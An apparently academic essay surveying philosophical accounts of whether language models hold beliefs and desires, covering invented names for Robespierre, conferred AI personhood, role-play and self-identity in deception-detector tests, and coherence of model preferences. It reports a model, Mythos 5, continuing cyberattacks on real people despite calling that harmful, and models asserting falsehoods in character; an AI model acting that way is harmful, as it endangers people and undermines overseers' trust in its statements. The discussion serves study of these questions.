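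A more serious mismatch is between what a model says and what it does. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 often agreed, when researchers asked, that continuing a cyberattack would be harmful. Yet in the institute's replays of the same situation, the model attacked just as often when researchers told it that the target was a real person (as reported in The Indian Express, *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, 2026). This gives some support to Sparrow and Flenady, who think we may doubt whether speakers mean what they say if they won't act on it. But people also do things they sincerely call wrong, so the result does not show that the model had no view about harm. On Fleig-Goldstein's account, it suggests that any commitment the model had to avoiding harm was weak.

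### Standing that a community confers

A community might hold machines accountable without settling whether they mean what they say. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers for practical purposes. They think communities can divide the bundle and give an AI system only the useful parts, for example the ability to make contracts but not the right to vote.

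One example comes from maritime law. A ship can cause great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind several companies, so courts can seize the ship itself and sell it to pay the victims. Another is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017. The law recognises the river as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have a duty to look after it, but does not state that the river is conscious.

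Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be no person to sue. A court could seize the agent's money or shut down its software if the agent had a stable identity that people could use to find it. They apply this argument to agents that persist and remember, rather than to the underlying language models.

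This is close to Searle's account of how a computer could owe money, but Leibo and colleagues go further. They deny that any deeper fact about what an AI system is could settle whether it is a person, and they say the same about human beings. That gives them an answer to Sparrow and Flenady, since a community could penalize a machine for its false statements even if the machine felt no remorse.

The proposal would still be a strange way to give something beliefs. Suppose a law took a dollar from a chatbot's account for every false statement. The chatbot would then have a liability, just as the ship does, but nobody thinks the ship understands the claims against it. Brandom also explains commitments by how people treat one another, but he requires a speaker to undertake commitments and keep score of other people's. The proposal therefore extends the institution claim to machines but gives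 little support to the idea that giving something a status is enough to give it a mind.

### A new name for Robespierre

Interpretivists ask whether beliefs and desires are the best explanation of what chatbots do, which they can do without deciding whether chatbots are answerable to anyone. The main rival is the view that a language model is a tool for passing on what people have written, like a library or a photocopier. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) calls this view bibliotechnism and begins by defending it.

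A photocopy of the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" is about Shakespeare because the original was, even if the page blew into the machine by accident. Lederman and Mahowald call such meaning derivative, and argue that new sentences can have it too. A program that takes a sentence from a book and replaces each name with another might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, even if nobody has ever written or thought it. The program copies the name from one place and the structure of the sentence from another. A language model does something similar on a larger scale, by picking up from human writing what makes a sentence intelligible. So writing new sentences does not show that a model has beliefs.

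New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and state some true facts using only the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But probably nobody had called him that before, so the name could not have inherited its reference from the training data.

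In a second example, the model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it. The parts did not exist until the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to be able to do this but did not test it.

A defender of bibliotechnism can look for some other person whose intentions give the name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald discuss four candidates.

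| Whose intentions might fix the reference | Their reply |
|---|---|
| The raters who gave feedback in training | Models without this training can probably invent names too. |
| The people who built the model | They might have built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. |
| The person who wrote the prompt | A random process could produce the same prompt by chance. |
| The reader | A reader could also understand marks that the wind made in sand, but those marks mean nothing. |

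Lederman and Mahowald regard the reader as the most promising candidate. But a simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This explanation also predicts that the model should answer Arras if we ask where Marion Starlight was born. For an interpretivist, this is evidence that the model has beliefs and intentions, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretivism some credence should become more confident that the model has them. They do not think this would make the models very special, since rabbits and perhaps even fish have them too.

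Lederman and Mahowald also discuss a social account of reference, which they attribute to Mandelkern and Linzen. On this account, we can refer to Shakespeare, whom none of us has met, because we belong to a community whose use of his name goes back to him. Whether a model can refer to him depends on whether it belongs to our speech community. But "Marion Starlight" is a new name with no earlier users, so the account alone cannot explain how it refers. A defender could add that only members of a community can introduce names, but would need an independent argument for that condition.

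List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that a system has free will, in a useful sense, if we have good explanatory reasons to view it as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives and control what it does. As in the argument from new names, the answer depends on whether beliefs and intentions actually help explain the system's behavior.

### Beliefs that change with the part

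The explanations work less well when a model seems to believe one thing in one conversation and the opposite in another. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses this problem because telling whether a model is lying requires knowing what it believes.

In one of their examples, Google's model Gemini is told that it is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. After a security incident, the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini assures him that they are, and describes the agent snapping to attention. This would count as a lie on a test of honesty, even though an author who writes a lying character is not lying. When the researchers told models in scenarios like this to stop role-playing and describe themselves, the models nearly always returned to their real identity. Gemini also often guessed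 that an AI researcher had written such instructions.

In another experiment, Gemini's instructions stated that it was Qwen, a different company's model. This time it was very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, nor did giving it much less plausible characters to play. Smith and colleagues think the instructions may really have changed what Gemini believed about itself.

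That is a charitable interpretation in Davidson's sense, because it makes the belief reasonable. A man who woke up with no memory would probably believe a nurse who told him his name was John, and a model may have little better evidence about which model it is. We can also interpret the White House case charitably, by attributing to Gemini the belief that it is writing fiction. But an interpreter can explain almost any inconsistency by saying that the model changed its mind or was playing a part. Unless tests like the request to stop role-playing can distinguish between the two, the explanation rules out very little.

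An interpretivist could attribute beliefs to the character in a conversation rather than to the model as a whole. The character may be consistent enough that its beliefs predict what it will say for many pages. But it may exist only for that conversation, and the same model can produce a character with opposite beliefs a moment later. People also play characters, but we can usually find out what an actor believes after the performance.

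The view that beliefs are inner representations gives little help at present in deciding what a chatbot believes. Fleig-Goldstein reports that Levinstein and Herrmann tested methods for reading beliefs from a model's internal states and found that they failed even on simple changes such as adding "not". Hofweber and colleagues suggested measuring a model's degree of belief in a sentence by the probability that it will agree with it. If the probability is 0.6 that it will say yes, 0.2 that it will say no and 0.2 that it will say something irrelevant, ignoring the irrelevant answers gives a degree of belief of 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. As they recognise, this works only if the model aims solely at truth. If it is playing a liar, the number measures only what it is likely to say. These are failures of particular methods, and someone who takes beliefs to be inner representations can hope for better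 ones.

### Do a model's choices fit together?

Desires raise the same problem, but researchers can at least test whether a model's choices are consistent. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, argues that language models have coherent value systems that emerged in training and don't just repeat biases in their data. The researchers elicit a model's preferences between outcomes and use them to calculate each outcome's utility, a number for how much the model values it.

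If a model prefers saving a library to saving a forest, a forest to a bridge, and a bridge to a library, no values assigned to the three outcomes can match its preferences. With only three outcomes, a system that chose at random would avoid such a circle three times out of four. But ten outcomes make 45 pairs, and the chance that random choices between them would fit any ranking is 10! ÷ 2⁴⁵, or about one in ten million. Coherent choices among many outcomes are therefore unlikely to be random. Mazeika and colleagues also examine whether models value gambles as expected utility theory requires. If a model values one outcome at 10 and another at 0, it should value a 50% chance of each at 5.

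A result like this supports Dennett's view that desires are patterns in behaviour, because a short list of values summarises a great many choices. It also weakens the objection that a model merely repeats whatever it has read, since the people who wrote that text disagree with one another. But a model could have learned to answer as one fairly consistent kind of person would. The coherence would then belong to a character the model plays, as the beliefs did in the conversations about Qwen, and different instructions might produce another set of coherent values.

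Critics can also object to forced choices. A model that has to name one of two outcomes will produce an apparent preference even if it has none, and its answer may depend on the wording or on which option comes first. Averaging over different versions of a question reduces this noise, but may hide the lack of a stable preference behind any single answer. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies, since the calculation assumes that the model picks what it values more, which is reasonable but can't be confirmed from the choices themselves.

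Coherent preferences do little to decide the dispute among Brandom's followers, because a system can have them without being answerable to anyone. They matter more for interpretivists, who need the same desires to explain both what a model says it would choose and what it does. The behaviour of Mythos 5 shows why they cannot take this for granted. A better test would be to give a working agent choices that require it to give something up, such as abandoning a task it could otherwise finish, and see whether it makes the sacrifices that its stated preferences imply.
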